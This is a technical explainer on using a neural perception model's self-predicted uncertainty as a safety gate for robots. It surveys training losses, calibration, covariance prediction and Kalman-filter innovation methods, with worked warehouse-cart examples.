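# Self-predicted uncertainty as a safety gate for robot perception without ground truth

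## What a predicted uncertainty is and how it can gate a robot

Robots use perception models, now mostly neural networks, to turn raw sensor data into measurements such as the distance to an obstacle or the force on a tool. Some of these models also estimate how far off each measurement may be. This estimate is the predicted uncertainty, σ (sigma), the standard deviation that the model assigns to the error of its own output. Engineers can use σ as a safety check, so that the robot acts when σ is small and does something more cautious when σ is large.

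A warehouse delivery cart points its depth camera down an aisle, and its perception model outputs a distance of 2.40 m to the nearest obstacle, with a predicted uncertainty of σ = 0.06 m. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of readings like this one lie within 6 cm of the true distance and about 95% within 12 cm. The cart's software lets it drive on if σ is at most 0.10 m and otherwise stops it, so here the cart drives on. This rule is a gate, and stopping is its fallback. Other robots might instead slow down, look again or call a person. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) defines the gate as a function that equals 1 (act) when an uncertainty score is at or below a threshold τ and 0 (defer) when it is above.

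Putting the threshold on σ has a theoretical justification. A classifier usually gives a probability for each label, which a gate can use, but a model that outputs a distance has nothing comparable unless it is built in. Rejecting a measurement therefore requires an estimate of its variance σ², as *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (2024) points out. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020) proved in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* that a threshold on the true variance is the best possible rule when the loss is the squared error for an answer and a constant λ for an abstention. The best answer to a given input has an expected squared error of σ², so answering is no worse than abstaining exactly when σ² ≤ λ.

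A robot has only an estimate of the true variance. Denis and colleagues also worked out how much loss a wrong estimate adds. It adds none if the estimate still puts the reading on the correct side of the threshold. Otherwise, the added loss is the gap between the true variance and the threshold, so the worst mistakes are very noisy readings with a small predicted σ.

### Errors, noise and unfamiliar conditions

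An error exists only relative to a ground truth, a trusted reference value. For a depth camera, getting one can be simple. *Calibration of Kinect for Xbox One and Comparison between the Two Generations* tests two versions of Microsoft's Kinect depth camera by placing them at distances of 0.80 to 4.00 m from a wall, measuring each distance with a laser distance meter and recording 100 depth images per position. The camera's error is the difference between its reading and the laser meter's. The reference has errors too, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) warns that any such evaluation should therefore be read with care. The usual remedy is a reference much more accurate than the sensor under test. *Accuracy and Resolution of Kinect Depth Data for Indoor Mapping Applications* (Khoshelham and Oude Elberink, 2012) checks a Kinect, whose errors run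 to centimetres, against a laser scanner with a nominal accuracy of 0.7 mm at 10 m.

Their work also shows why a single σ for the whole sensor is not enough. The Kinect projects a pattern of infrared speckles and measures how far each speckle shifts sideways in the image. The shift changes less with each extra metre as the object gets farther away, so the same error in the shift (about half a pixel) produces a depth error that grows with the square of the distance. Khoshelham and Oude Elberink pointed the camera at a door from ten distances, fitted a flat plane to the measured points each time and took the scatter around the plane as the random error. It grew from a few millimetres at 0.5 m to about 4 cm at 5 m. Noise that varies with the input in this way is called heteroscedastic, and so is a model whose predicted noise varies with the input. A person can write down the formula for the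 Kinect's noise, but nobody can do this for a network that infers distance from a photograph, so the network has to learn σ from data.

Neither the door test nor σ captures a constant offset in the camera's readings. A fitted plane absorbs any such offset, so a camera that read 10 cm too long everywhere would have produced the same scatter. This is one reason the laser scanner was also necessary. In the metrologists' sense, σ describes only the spread of errors around zero. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) states the accompanying assumption that the errors are unbiased. A knock to the camera mount can break that assumption without changing the scatter.

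Researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the measurement, such as the Kinect's half-pixel jitter, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better data could reduce it. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) helped popularise the distinction with networks that estimate depth from one photograph. The networks' aleatoric uncertainty was high for distant surfaces, reflective surfaces and the edges of objects. Their epistemic uncertainty was high for people, who were rare in the training images.

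Kendall and Gal trained the same network on a quarter, half and all of Make3D, a set of 400 training images with laser-scanned depths. Going from a quarter of the data to all of it cut the root-mean-square error from 5.76 to 3.87 and the epistemic variance from 7.73 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance hardly changed (0.506 to 0.485). When they ran the fully trained network on indoor images from a different collection, epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and aleatoric variance fell slightly, to 0.461. On average, then, a gate that used only aleatoric variance would have had no basis for refusing more readings in unfamiliar surroundings. But epistemic variance is slow to estimate, because Kendall and Gal's method runs the network 50 times per image with random parts switched off. For a network that took 150 ms per image on their hardware, that could take over seven seconds.

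Researchers dispute how far this generalises. Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data, but Bickford Smith and colleagues list that claim as misleading. A network's "aleatoric" output is only an estimate learned from finite training data, and it can be badly wrong. A learned σ might go up or down on unfamiliar input, and one experiment on one pair of datasets isn't enough to tell which.

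Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the design of the system. *JUCAL* (2026) observes that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which for a robot means adding a sensor. A single camera facing a blank wall gets little information about distance, however many photographs its network trained on, and an ultrasonic rangefinder next to it would remove most of the doubt. Similarly, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) observes that a richer model can find structure in what a simpler model treats as irreducible noise. Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty may also be hard to separate in practice. *Position* (2025), a critique of methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, cites work in which they correlate strongly. For a gate, the cause of the uncertainty matters less than whether σ rises when errors rise.

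Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of use and those of training or calibration. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. A shift can also be gradual, as when wear in the drone's actuators slowly makes a learned model of its motion wrong. Sometimes only the job differs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that a cleaning robot and a medical delivery robot in the same hospital meet different data. According to Sinha and colleagues, confidence estimates are hard to keep accurate under such shifts, which is also when the robot most needs them.

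### Ranking and scale

A σ can be good or bad in two separate respects, ranking and scale. Its ranking is good if larger σ goes with larger error, whatever the size of σ in metres. Its scale is good if σ is as large as the actual errors on average. Five invented readings from the warehouse cart show the difference. In this example, a laser has measured the true distances, so the errors are known. All values are in metres.

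| Reading | Reported distance | True distance | Error | σ | σ halved | σ of A and E swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 1.22 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.24 |
| B | 2.40 | 2.33 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| C | 2.90 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| D | 3.80 | 3.64 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| E | 4.70 | 4.92 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The original σ column does well on both counts. Its root mean square is 0.13 m, the same as that of the errors. Its order is also nearly right, with only B and C swapped. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.9. With the threshold at 0.10 m, the cart accepts A, B and C and stops for D and E.

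Halving every σ doesn't change their order, so the rank correlation stays at 0.9. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) explains that rescaling cannot affect this measure. But D now has a σ of 0.07 m and passes the threshold despite an error of 0.16 m. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) warns more generally that even a perfect ranking can fail a calibration test.

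Swapping the σ values of A and E instead preserves the scale, since the average σ is unchanged, but ruins the ranking (the correlation is now −0.7). As a result, the cart stops for A, its most accurate reading, and drives on with E, its least accurate.

Calibration is a stricter standard than scale, because σ must match the errors within groups of readings as well as overall. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) defines a model as calibrated if, among all readings with any given σ, the mean squared error equals σ². To check this, Levi and colleagues sort the readings by σ, divide them into bins and compare the two quantities in each bin. A model that produced many readings like those in the swapped column would fail. A model that gave every reading a σ of 0.13 m could pass, but it would be useless to the cart, because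 a threshold of 0.10 m would refuse every reading and one of 0.15 m would accept every reading. Levi and colleagues therefore also report how widely the σ values spread.

Bad scale is easier to repair than bad ordering. Levi and colleagues multiply every σ by one constant, fitted on readings with known errors. A factor of two would restore the halved column exactly. Multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change the order of the σ values, so it can't repair the swapped column.

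Some gates don't set their threshold in metres. Gaus and colleagues use uncertainty only to rank inputs, and compare methods at thresholds that accept the same share of them. Denis and colleagues set the threshold at a quantile, for instance the value that 60% of a batch of σ values fall below. If every σ in the batch were halved, the threshold would halve too, and the same readings would pass. The engineer then knows how often the cart will stop, but not how wrong the accepted distances are. If the σ values shrink after the threshold is set, say because the lighting changes, more readings pass, just as they would with a threshold in metres. A gate can therefore fail because its σ values rank readings badly or because their scale is wrong, and a good result on one is no evidence about the other.

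### What a gate lets through

Two percentages describe a gate in use. The acceptance rate is the share of readings that it lets through. Many papers call this coverage, a word that others keep for the share of true values inside predicted intervals. The accepted error rate is the share of accepted readings that are wrong or exceed the error limit. Suppose the cart has enough clearance to tolerate errors of up to 0.15 m. With the original σ column, moving the threshold gives:

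| Threshold on σ | Readings accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | A | 20% | 0% |
| 0.10 m | A, B, C | 60% | 0% |
| 0.15 m | A, B, C, D | 80% | 25% |
| 0.25 m | all five | 100% | 40% |

A looser gate stops the cart less often but accepts more bad readings. Denis and colleagues proved that, with the true variance, raising the threshold never increases the share of refusals and never lowers the average squared error of accepted readings. Halving every σ while keeping the threshold at 0.10 m has the same effect as doubling the threshold, giving an acceptance rate of 80% and an accepted error rate of 25%. In the swapped column, the acceptance rate stays at 60% but the accepted error rate rises from zero to one in three, so a supervisor who only counted stops would not notice the problem.

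Where to set the threshold depends on what mistakes and stops cost. Gaus and colleagues propose minimising

J(τ) = C_err × accepted error rate × acceptance rate + C_def × (1 − acceptance rate),

where C_err is the cost of acting on a wrong reading and C_def the cost of deferring to the fallback. If a wrong move costs ten times as much as a stop, the four thresholds in the table cost 0.8, 0.4, 2.2 and 4.0 stops per reading, and 0.10 m wins. If a wrong move costs only half as much as a stop, accepting everything is cheapest. The formula cannot supply the costs, and for a cart that shares its aisles with people they are hard to write down at all.

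It also assumes that the fallback has a fixed penalty and never fails. Sinha and colleagues stress that a robot must always do something, even when a monitor has flagged its perception as unreliable. Their drone might respond by landing, which is unsafe on a busy road. Stopping a cart suddenly in front of a forklift is also unsafe. They also point out that a vehicle will probably meet only one kind of weather on a given trip, so its readings are not independent. An accepted error rate of 1% over a year could mean an occasional bad reading or, far more dangerously, a few foggy days on which nearly all the readings were bad.

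### When there is no reference

The error rates and rank correlations came from the column of true distances, which the cart does not have on an ordinary working day. Its software can count acceptances and stops, but it cannot compute the errors that people use both to train σ and to check it. Kendall and Gal needed no labels for uncertainty itself, because their training loss (a form of Gaussian likelihood in the basic derivation) balances σ against the observed error, but they did need true depths. Denis and colleagues can set the acceptance rate from unlabelled readings but must still learn the variance from labelled ones. The scaling constant of Levi and colleagues also requires known errors, as does conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into intervals. This need for true values is the main problem in the subject, and it is worst for a silent fault, a sensor failure that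 yields plausible but wrong readings and that nothing reports to the model.

Engineers have several substitutes for a reference, each with its own gaps. A redundant sensor can measure the same distance, so that disagreement reveals an error in at least one sensor. Sinha and colleagues recommend such extra sensors and consistency checks, but two cameras behind the same dirty window can agree and both be wrong. A motion model can predict the next reading. For example, if the wheels have carried the cart half a metre towards a shelf, the distance to the shelf should have shrunk by the same amount. This comparison misses a constant offset, because the offset cancels out. A second network can process the same data, but it may well make the same mistakes if it learned from the same images. Engineers can also simulate faults by blurring images or corrupting signals whose correct values they already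 have. This gives them exact errors, but only for the faults they thought to simulate.

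## Noise models trained on measured errors

If engineers can measure a perception model's errors during training, they can train the model to predict the size of those errors. Most methods for doing so build on a loss function that David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed for neural networks in 1994. For each input x, such as a depth image, the network outputs a measurement μ and a variance σ². Training compares both with the true value y through the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one reading is

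L = ½[log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²].

Apart from a constant, this is minus the logarithm of the bell curve's height at y, so the loss is low when the true value falls where the predicted curve is high. Raising σ shrinks the second term but increases the first. Kendall and Gal point out that without the first term, a network could bring its loss to zero by predicting infinite uncertainty everywhere. Their networks output log σ² instead of σ², which keeps the variance positive and avoids division by zero.

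To find the best σ², hold μ fixed and differentiate:

∂L/∂σ² = [σ² − (y − μ)²]/(2σ⁴).

For a single reading, this is zero when σ² equals the squared residual, (y − μ)². But inputs that look the same to the network can have different residuals, so the best it can do is to predict their average:

σ² = E[(y − μ)² | x] = Var(y | x) + (E[y | x] − μ)².

The first term on the right is noise. The second is the square of the network's own bias on inputs like x.

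Suppose the warehouse cart's network overestimates the distance to a dark shelf by 14 cm half the time and by 2 cm the other half. Its bias is 8 cm, and its errors have a standard deviation of 6 cm. The mean squared residual is (0.14² + 0.02²)/2 = 0.01 m², so the average loss is lowest at σ = 0.10 m, where it is −1.80. The loss is −1.42 at σ = 0.06 m, which accounts for the noise alone, and −1.48 at σ = 0.20 m.

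So σ does include an offset if the offset was in the training data. But the offset appears only as extra spread, and nothing in the output shows that the shelf is always nearer than the cart's reading.

Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, separate the two terms. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct pictures of handwritten digits and to predict a σ for every pixel. The pictures had no added noise, yet σ was high along the edges of the pen strokes, where compression had lost detail. They then added noise in a known pattern and trained a second network. Subtracting the first network's variances from the second's recovered the noise pattern. This method requires clean and noisy versions of the same data, which a robot rarely has. A gate doesn't need to separate the terms, because it uses the size of the whole error.

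### When a large σ holds back the measurement

The same loss also trains μ, and here σ has a side effect. The gradient with respect to μ is

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y)/σ².

A larger σ weakens the correction of μ. An error of 10 cm gives a gradient of 10 if σ is 0.10 m but only 0.4 if σ is 0.50 m. Kendall and Gal call this loss attenuation and consider it an advantage because readings with noisy or wrong labels influence the network less. On Make3D, an outdoor depth dataset, adding σ to their network cut the relative error from 0.167 to 0.149, but the root-mean-square error barely changed (3.92 and 3.93).

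Training can go wrong when σ is large only because the network has not yet learned to measure something. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, using a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of 0.01. A network trained on squared error alone fitted the curve in about 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, the network still had part of the curve wrong after 10 million updates, and this result held across optimisers, settings and architectures.

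Seitzer and colleagues found that the network first fits roughly a straight line and raises σ to match the residuals. It then begins to fit one part of the wave, and σ shrinks there. Once σ is about as large as the residual, the size of the gradient is roughly 1/|μ − y|, so a point with an error of 0.01 produces a gradient of about 100, while a point with an error of 0.5 produces a gradient of about 2. The well-fitted part of the wave increasingly dominates training, as if the badly fitted points were sampled about a hundred times less often than under uniform sampling.

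Points that a network neglects in this way may be the ones a robot needs most. In a simulated task where the network predicted how an object would slide, the Gaussian loss left a fraction of the data with large errors and high σ. Seitzer and colleagues found that these cases were the most important because they captured the non-trivial physical interactions. A gate would handle such a network safely, because σ is high where the errors are high, but the robot would keep stopping in situations that a better-trained network could have measured.

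Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each reading's loss by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for μ becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β), which is the same as under the original loss when β = 0 and the same as under squared error when β = 1. They recommend β = 0.5 as a starting point. The table gives root-mean-square errors from their tests, each in its dataset's own units.

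| Task | Gaussian loss | β-NLL, β = 0.5 | Squared error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (tabular data) | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Yacht (tabular data) | 1.22 | 2.35 | 0.78 |
| Sliding object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 |
| Robot arm, pick and place | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00103 |
| Depth from indoor photographs | 0.3854 | 0.3789 | 0.3776 |

The weighted loss gives a large gain on both object-motion tasks and a small one on depth, but it does worse on the yacht data. Better measurements did not always come with a better σ. On the depth images, the log-likelihood (higher is better) fell from −4.52 to −7.50 with β = 0.5.

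Stirn and colleagues wanted to guarantee that adding a σ output would never make the measurement worse, a property they call faithfulness. During training, they multiply the gradient for μ by σ², which cancels the division by σ² and leaves the plain squared-error gradient. They also stop the gradient for σ² from altering any layers that the two outputs share. At every step, μ then gets the same updates as in a network with no σ output, so its accuracy is the same.

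On 11 public tabular datasets, with targets rescaled to unit variance, the faithful network had the same errors as the measurement-only network, as the theorem requires. The ordinary Gaussian loss did far worse on some of them, with a root-mean-square error of 0.657 on the yacht data and 0.533 on a naval dataset, against 0.0226 and 0.0247 for the faithful network. The guarantee doesn't cover σ. On the Boston housing data the faithful network had an average log-likelihood of −17.4, while a fixed variance of 1 for every input scored −0.965. A score that low means some errors were many times larger than their σ, and those are the readings a gate most needs to refuse. Learning σ also can't improve μ under this method, a limitation Stirn and colleagues acknowledge.

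### Findings from 2025 and 2026

*CAAL* (2026), a study of atmospheric data, still uses both remedies as standard baselines. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the weakened gradient again and calls it "optimization laziness". But newer experiments have changed our understanding of how often the failure occurs and what else can go wrong.

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, generally did not see μ stall. Many of the older methods worked well if training continued until μ had converged and σ was then recalibrated on held-out data (labelled examples not used in training). Without held-out data, σ shrank almost to zero, because a large modern network can fit every training example exactly, noise included. Its training residuals then vanish, and the loss keeps falling as σ falls. On new inputs the errors return but σ stays tiny. For a gate, this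 is much worse than a stalled μ, because it would let nearly every reading through.

Their own method trains the measurement network first, freezes it and then fits σ on held-out data, using a linear layer that reads the network's intermediate layers. They chose intermediate layers because the final ones may have discarded information that σ depends on. For example, a distance network might learn to ignore image brightness, which doesn't affect distance, even though dark images are noisier. Faithful training carries the same risk because it keeps σ from shaping the shared layers. For one energy property in a dataset of small molecules, their method had a negative log-likelihood of −3.46, against −2.86 for β-NLL and −2.32 for faithful training (lower is better). For another property, β-NLL did better, with −1.40 against −1.04 for their method.

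Another option is to have the network output μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead of μ and σ². *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) found this much more stable. With the usual outputs, the predicted variance collapsed on inputs far from the training data, where it should grow for a gate to work. With the alternative, it stayed roughly constant there, which is better but still does not signal that an input is unfamiliar. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found that the alternative can reduce accuracy when the data contain no noise. Learning σ does not always harm μ, and in *Halo* (2026) it improved the point estimates of time-series forecasts. No version of the loss has proved best in every case, so a robot's developers would have to compare several on their own held-out data.

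### DICE: predicting the error of an existing sensor

Many robots already have a working measurement algorithm that lacks only an uncertainty estimate, σ. In *Deep Inference for Covariance Estimation*, Liu, Ok and colleagues (2018) left such an algorithm unchanged and trained a separate network, DICE, to predict the covariance of its errors. Because the algorithm's output μ is fixed, this avoids a problem of joint training, in which a large predicted σ can slow the learning of μ.

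The algorithm performed visual odometry, which estimates a camera's motion by aligning each image with the previous one. It goes wrong in front of blank walls and when something in the scene moves. Liu and colleagues recorded Kinect images in a room with a Vicon motion-capture system, which tracks objects precisely with cameras around the room. They calculated the error at each step by subtracting the motion measured by Vicon from the odometry estimate, and collected about 42,500 image-error pairs. During recording, a person walked in and out of view, and the team moved objects so that the network could not memorise the room.

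An odometry error has several components, such as forward, sideways and rotation. A single variance therefore becomes a covariance matrix R, with the variance of each component on its diagonal and terms elsewhere that describe how the components vary together. The loss has the same form as before:

log|R| + eᵀR⁻¹e,

where e is the vector of errors and |R| is the determinant of R. The matrix must be positive definite, which means that every combination of errors has a positive variance. Most sets of numbers that a network might output would break this rule. DICE therefore outputs the entries of two simpler matrices, L and D, and computes R = LDLᵀ. L is triangular with ones on its diagonal, and D is diagonal with entries that an exponential function keeps positive. Any output then gives a valid R.

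The network was small even for its time, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 256 units. It shrank each image to 48 × 64 grey pixels and took about 0.01 s per prediction. Nobody knows the true R for a real image, so Liu and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated position sensor whose noise they had designed. The predictions came close to the true covariances within 25 passes through the data.

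For the real camera, Liu and colleagues reconstructed whole trajectories. Small odometry errors add up, so the reconstructed path ends in the wrong place. They supplied the true displacement between the first and last positions, and an optimiser spread the discrepancy over the steps, changing those with large covariances most. They compared DICE against two alternatives, a constant covariance for all images and CELLO, an earlier method that uses hand-designed features to find similar training images and look up their errors. The table shows the mean position error in metres.

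| Recording | Constant | CELLO | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person from the training data walks past | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Blank walls | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New person walks past twice | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

DICE helped most where people moved through the scene, a situation that the hand-designed features described poorly. It did not improve orientation estimates, and the constant covariance gave orientation estimates that were 3.3 degrees more accurate on the blank walls.

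Two details limit what this implies for a gate. DICE's loss assumes that errors average zero, but a person crossing the image probably drags the odometry in one direction. DICE predicted a covariance stretched along the person's path, so it treated what may be a bias as spread, as in the example of the dark shelf. The evidence on new surroundings is also weak, because all three recordings in the table came from the training environment. Liu and colleagues also tested DICE on a public recording with a different room and different people, but they first added its first 400 samples to the training data. DICE then reached an average log-likelihood of 9.63, against 8.62 for the constant covariance, but the average includes those 400 samples. It remains unknown how DICE would have done in the new room without retraining.

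### Correlated errors in a Kalman filter

Robots often feed σ into a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines a prediction of the robot's state with each new measurement. In the simplest case, the filter moves its prediction towards the measurement by a fraction called the gain,

K = P/(P + σ²),

where P is the variance of the prediction. Suppose the cart's wheels predict a distance of 2.50 m to an obstacle, with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, and the camera measures 2.40 m with σ = 0.06 m. The gain is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0036) = 0.74, and the combined estimate is 2.43 m. With σ = 0.30 m, the gain falls to 0.10 and the estimate stays at 2.49 m. The filter doesn't refuse a doubtful reading as a gate would. It gives the reading less weight.

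When a sensor measures several quantities, the correlations between their errors also matter. Suppose the camera also measures an obstacle's sideways position, with the same σ as the distance and a correlation of 0.9 between the two errors. If an ultrasonic rangefinder shows that the camera's distance is 10 cm too long, the sideways position is probably about 9 cm off too, and the filter can correct it. The standard deviation of the sideways error falls to 0.44 of its former value. A filter that has only the two variances leaves the sideways position unchanged.

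Russell and Reale (2019), in *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured how much predicted uncertainty helps a Kalman filter estimate velocity. They rendered videos of objects moving through space at constant velocity and trained a network to locate the object in each frame. The network also output six values describing the covariance of the three position errors. The filter combined these outputs across frames to estimate the object's velocity. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, they fixed the position estimates and changed only the covariance.

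| Covariance in the filter | Mean velocity error (mm/s) | Median (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Learned variances, no correlations | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Learned, with correlations | 1.36 | 0.32 |

Most of the improvement came from the correlations. The improvement shrank when Russell and Reale altered the colours of the test images in a way not represented in the training data. The mean error with the learned covariance rose to 1.87 mm/s, against 2.14 mm/s for the fixed one. Adding an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, using Kendall and Gal's method of repeated runs, reduced the error to 1.56 mm/s.

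Russell and Reale also trained the covariance through the filter, adjusting it to reduce the error of the filter's final estimate. This made no difference in the simulation, but it did on KITTI, a set of recordings from a car, where a network estimated the car's motion from pairs of images. A standard Kalman filter assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but here they were strongly correlated. As a result, the covariance learned directly from errors increased the filter's position error per frame from 0.147 m (with a fixed covariance) to 0.162 m, although it improved the heading. Training through the filter cut the position error to 0.138 m by inflating the uncertainty of readings whose errors were correlated over time. The resulting σ is good for the filter but no longer gives the likely error of a single reading, so comparing it with a gate's threshold in metres would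 be misleading.

A filter designed for correlated errors removed most of the problem, with a position error of 0.129 m using the directly learned covariance and 0.128 m using the other. The network still did not predict how errors correlate over time, which Russell and Reale left to future work. Because of these correlations, a gate cannot treat several consecutive frames with low predicted uncertainty as independent checks.

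### f-Cal: calibrating a whole batch

The Gaussian loss scores one reading at a time, but a single error of 7 cm cannot show whether a σ of 6 cm was right. Bhatt, Mani and colleagues (2022), in *f-Cal*, therefore added a second loss that compares a whole batch of training examples with what calibrated predictions would produce. It works as follows:

1. For each example in the batch, the network predicts μ and σ.
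2. The program computes the normalised residual z = (y − μ)/σ. If the predictions are calibrated and the errors Gaussian, the z values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. It draws K of the z values at random, squares them and adds them up. With calibrated predictions, this sum follows a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom, which has mean K and variance 2K.
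4. It repeats the draw many times and fits a chi-squared distribution to the sums.
5. It measures the distance between the fitted distribution and the ideal one. This distance is the f-Cal loss, and Bhatt and colleagues tested two ways of measuring it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance.
6. Training minimises (1 − λ) × the ordinary loss + λ × the f-Cal loss, where λ sets the balance between accuracy and calibration.

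The cart's five invented readings from the first section give a feel for the sum in step 3. With K = 5, it should be about 5, give or take 3. (Bhatt and colleagues found that K has to exceed about 50 for good calibration.)

| σ values | Sum of squared z |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.3 |
| All halved | 17.0 |
| A and E swapped | 56.8 |
| 0.13 m for every reading | 4.8 |

The sum flags both the halved and the swapped σ values, but it does not flag the constant σ of 0.13 m, which is useless to a gate. When the pooled errors follow a bell curve, the batch comparison does not push the network to vary σ, so any useful ranking must come from the ordinary loss.

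Bhatt and colleagues tested f-Cal on depth estimation and object detection, mostly with data from cars. They measured calibration by dividing the predicted bell curve into slices of equal probability and checking whether equal shares of the true values fell into each. The mismatch is the expected calibration error, which is ideally zero. On KITTI depth images, this error, multiplied by 100, was 2.39 with the Gaussian loss alone, 2.36 with temperature scaling (a one-constant correction like that of Levi and colleagues), and 0.074 with the Kullback–Leibler version of f-Cal. With f-Cal, the root-mean-square depth error rose slightly, from 2.850 to 2.911.

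f-Cal reduced accuracy more in object detection. On KITTI, it cut the calibration error from 0.304 to 0.162, but mean average precision, the standard accuracy score, fell from 54.5 to 51.9. The Wasserstein version cut the calibration error further, to 0.115, but lowered mean average precision to 48.0. Bhatt and colleagues write that f-Cal improves calibration "without sacrificing deterministic performance", which fits their results on Cityscapes street scenes (38.3 before, 38.5 after) but not those on KITTI. They attribute the drop in accuracy to real errors that don't follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. In a synthetic test with skewed noise, the drop shrank as they made the noise more nearly Gaussian.

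The f-Cal paper also describes not needing held-out data as an advantage of the method. The 2026 results of Jordahn and colleagues cast some doubt on this. f-Cal computes its z values on training batches, so a network that has memorised its training examples could match σ perfectly to its training residuals, which would be much smaller than its errors on new images. The good test scores from 2022 suggest that this did not happen with those networks and datasets, but a developer with a larger network would still need held-out data to check.

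f-Cal still needs a label for every example, because each z contains y. Bhatt and colleagues further assume that the examples are independent and that the conditions of use match those of training, with epistemic uncertainty low. And the label is itself a measurement. If a laser reference scatters by 3 cm, that scatter goes into the residuals and from there into σ, whichever of these losses the developer chooses. A σ that is too large for this reason makes the robot stop more often than necessary. A constant offset in the reference does more harm, since the network learns to reproduce it in μ, and the residuals that train σ show no sign of it.

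## Learning sensor noise when no reference exists

DICE learned its covariances in a room with a motion-capture system, which supplied the true error of every training example. A warehouse cart has no such system on its rounds, but its Kalman filter uses wheel data to predict each camera reading before it arrives. The differences between the predicted and actual readings carry information about the camera's noise.

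### What the innovation contains

Engineers call this mismatch the innovation. It equals z − Hx̂, where z is the reading, x̂ is the predicted state and H is the matrix that converts a state into the reading it should produce. An error in the prediction and an error in the sensor both contribute to it. If the two are independent, their covariances add up:

S = HPHᵀ + R,

where S is the covariance of the innovation, P that of the prediction and R that of the sensor noise. For a single distance reading, R is just σ².

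In the earlier example, the cart's prediction had a variance P of 0.01 m² and its camera had a variance of 0.0036 m² (σ = 0.06 m), so the innovations have a variance of 0.0136 m². An engineer who knows P can subtract it from the innovation variance and recover the camera's σ without measuring a true distance. But any error in P causes an error in the result. If the filter's P is too small, at 0.005 m², the subtraction leaves 0.0086 m² and the camera's σ comes out at 0.09 m. If P is too large, at 0.02 m², the estimate of the camera's variance is negative.

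The way errors develop over time can separate the two sources. Suppose the engineer takes the change between two successive camera readings and removes the movement that the wheels reported. The true distance cancels, leaving

d₁ = v₂ − v₁ + w₁,

where v₁ and v₂ are the camera's errors and w₁ is the error in the wheels' report, with variance Q. The next difference is d₂ = v₃ − v₂ + w₂. The camera error v₂ appears in both, with opposite signs, so if all the errors are independent,

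Var(d) = Q + 2R and Cov(d₁, d₂) = −R.

A camera reading that is too long makes one difference too large and the next too small, whereas wheel slip affects only one difference. With a camera σ of 0.06 m and a wheel error of 0.02 m per step, the differences have a variance of 0.0076 m², and consecutive differences have a covariance of −0.0036 m². The engineer can solve for both noise levels from these two values.

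Kost, Duník and colleagues (2025), in *Unobservable Systems*, generalize this calculation. They combine several successive measurements to cancel the unknown state, leaving a residual whose covariance is a linear function of Q and R, and then fit Q and R by least squares. The method requires zero-mean noise and an exact model of how the state changes and how the sensor responds to it, but the noise need not be Gaussian. Barak Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, lists similar requirements for the formula for S and adds that the errors must be independent of each other and over time.

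The assumption most likely to fail for a camera is that its errors are independent over time. Russell and Reale found strongly correlated errors between video frames from a car. If half of each error carries over into the next reading on average, the covariance of successive differences shrinks to −R/4, and the calculation gives the cart's camera a σ of 3 cm instead of 6 cm. A constant offset, the extreme case, cancels from every difference.

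Correlated innovations can warn of a wrong model. Almuhaihi and Bernstein (2026), in *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics*, start from the principle that if the sensor noise is uncorrelated over time, the innovations are uncorrelated exactly when the process noise (the random part of the motion) is too. Their filter adjusts its model of the process noise to minimize the correlation in the innovations. If the camera's errors were correlated instead, the filter would adjust the wrong part of the model. Ala, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Physics constrained learning of stochastic characteristics*, note that wrong covariances can cause a filter to diverge, and that most existing methods for finding unknown covariances rely on innovations.

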